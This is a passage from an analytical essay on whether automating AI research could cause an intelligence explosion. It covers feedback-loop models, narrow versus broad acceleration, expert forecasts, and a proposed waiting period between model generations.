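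The software and chip loops can also sustain each other, even if each would fade out alone. Suppose a 10% improvement in either one leads to a further 6% improvement in itself and a 5% improvement in the other. Alone, each loop's gains would shrink from 10% to 6% to 3.6%. If both start with a 10% improvement, each gets 6% from itself and 5% from the other, or 11% in total. The next round brings about 12%, and the gains keep growing.

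*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research, in which progress in one kind makes the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. The paper derives the general condition for explosive growth, which is that these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result, provided that AI takes over the rest fast enough.

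The infinity is again not literal. The finding that the other sectors need little automation is more useful, although it comes from one simulation.

The same reasoning applies to a single company that spends its revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an equation for this case but don't put numbers into it. Their calibration of the research loop gives a strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. If we leave out data, the condition with revenue is approximately

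$$0.56 + 6.5\,b + 6.5\,s\,b > 1$$

where $b$ is the proportional increase in the company's chip budget from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $s$ is the share of research effort that comes from compute. The second term is the extra training compute that the money buys, and the third is the extra compute for research. If $s$ is 0.6, the company passes the threshold when $b$ is above about 0.042, or 4% more money per point.

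AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or about 8% more revenue per point. If better models caused somewhat more than half of this growth, and chip budgets rose in proportion, the combined loop would already be past the threshold.

I would not put much weight on this calculation. Revenue also grows because more people hear about AI, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of laboratories' spending. Chip prices could also rise if every company tried to buy more at once. But the calculation shows that a software loop with half the strength it needs to accelerate on its own could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates.

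The larger loop would be slower, and outsiders could see more of it and interrupt it in more ways. An explosion that needed new factories would involve suppliers, power companies and governments in several countries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The software loop, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat as the classic case in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, is the only one that could run almost entirely inside one company.

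### Fast research and a slower economy

All of these models treat capability as one number, so they can't show a takeoff that is fast in some fields and slow in others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research.

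Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the percentage by which algorithmic improvement speeds up when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher. Progress in algorithms accelerates if $\mathcal{E}$ is above 1. Broad capability accelerates only if

$$\mathcal{E} + s_B > 1$$

where $s_B$ describes how the benefit of better algorithms for broad capability changes. If each further 1% of efficiency does less for broad capability than the last, $s_B$ is negative.

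Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.1 and $s_B$ is −0.2. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%. Laboratories would see the loop accelerate while their customers saw products improve more slowly each year.

Progress could be uneven across fields because new algorithms are quick to test, whereas progress in biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, may have to wait for slower and noisier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term progress is more likely to be fast in software, mathematics and games and slow in messier work than to accelerate everywhere, though the gains could still spread.

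A narrow acceleration could also look broader than it is. According to Ord, if METR's time horizon became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but it might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas. So even a very steep rise on such a measure is weak evidence about the abilities it leaves out.

Economic growth depends on more than research. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. AI's economic effects so far are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment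 over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

Executives' expectations are weak evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet, but they suggest that Christiano's measure could show little change until well into a takeoff that is fast by Davidson's.

A takeoff confined to checkable work could still do a lot of damage, since finding and exploiting software flaws is checkable work. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders might both speed up in this area. They are more worried about fields where defence depends on the physical world. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

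### What people expect

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes one of the fastest takeoffs anyone has set out in detail. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and is vastly superhuman by the end of that year. In December 2025, the same group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. If they are right that AI will help less early on, full automation will come later, but research will speed up more sharply when it arrives.

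Other forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. His forecast is about full automation, so it could be right even if progress barely sped up afterwards.

In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

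Clark's forecast gives a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 60% chance that full automation would then bring more than three years' progress within a year. Together, these imply roughly a 36% chance of both. METR's experts and the superforecasters estimated the chance of a similar outcome, a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the combined forecast is nearly twice the experts' estimate and more than four times the superforecasters'. The calculation treats the two 60% figures as independent, and a system that could do all the research might not be used straight away.

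METR's respondents also made their forecasts before the autumn of 2026. If Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled since then, 8% now looks low. The comparison is indirect, because the new estimate covers benchmark scores at one company, while the respondents were asked about effective compute.

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from assisting with research to doing it autonomously, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. It isn't obvious which group to trust, because the academics have less at stake commercially but the laboratory staff have seen more of the evidence. Twenty of the 25 still counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

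Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes an intermediate position in *On Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He expects automated research to expand the laboratories' effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, but leaves open how much this will speed up progress. The table of months above shows why someone could accept the workforce forecast and still be unsure about the speedup.

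In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change outside the laboratory to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of this is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration.

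Chan and colleagues also expect institutions to be slow, but find this alarming because laws and safeguards may not be ready in time. Both views can be right, because institutions slow AI's effects in the wider economy much more than they slow the loop itself, unless someone designs a rule for the loop. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators before AI alters much of what it does, whereas a laboratory can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready.

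### Making each cycle longer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including a required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

A wait like this lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. It slows a fast loop proportionally much more than a slow one. A 90-day wait makes a year-long generation about a quarter longer, but it makes a month-long generation about four times as long.

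Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. With no wait between generations, a laboratory completes 11 in 23 months, and the last few take only weeks or days. With a three-month wait after each generation, it completes three in the same period, and it can never complete more than four a year, however good the AI gets.

The wait limits the number of generations but not the gain from each one. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential when every cycle takes the same time, if each cycle brings a proportionally larger gain than the last. In the example, the three generations would have to achieve as much as the 11 to cancel out the wait. A laboratory could partly offset the wait by using its existing model to collect improvements in the meantime and putting them all into the next model. Capability would then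 rise in fewer but larger jumps, and Ord counts larger jumps as a danger because they give society less chance to learn from intermediate systems.

Ord and Chan et al. both mention another option, limiting how much capability may increase in a given period. This would also restrict the size of the jumps, but enforcing it would require measuring capability accurately, and the best models already score near the top of many benchmarks. A wait is easier to check, since a regulator mainly needs to know when a laboratory finished a model and when it began using that model for research.

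Even so, the rule would have to define "much stronger". Otherwise, a laboratory could avoid the wait by moving through a series of slightly stronger models, or by improving the harness around a model it was already allowed to use. The rule would also have to cover use inside the company, because the loop can run many times before the company releases a new product. A wait that bound only some laboratories would slow them relative to their rivals, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying international agreements.
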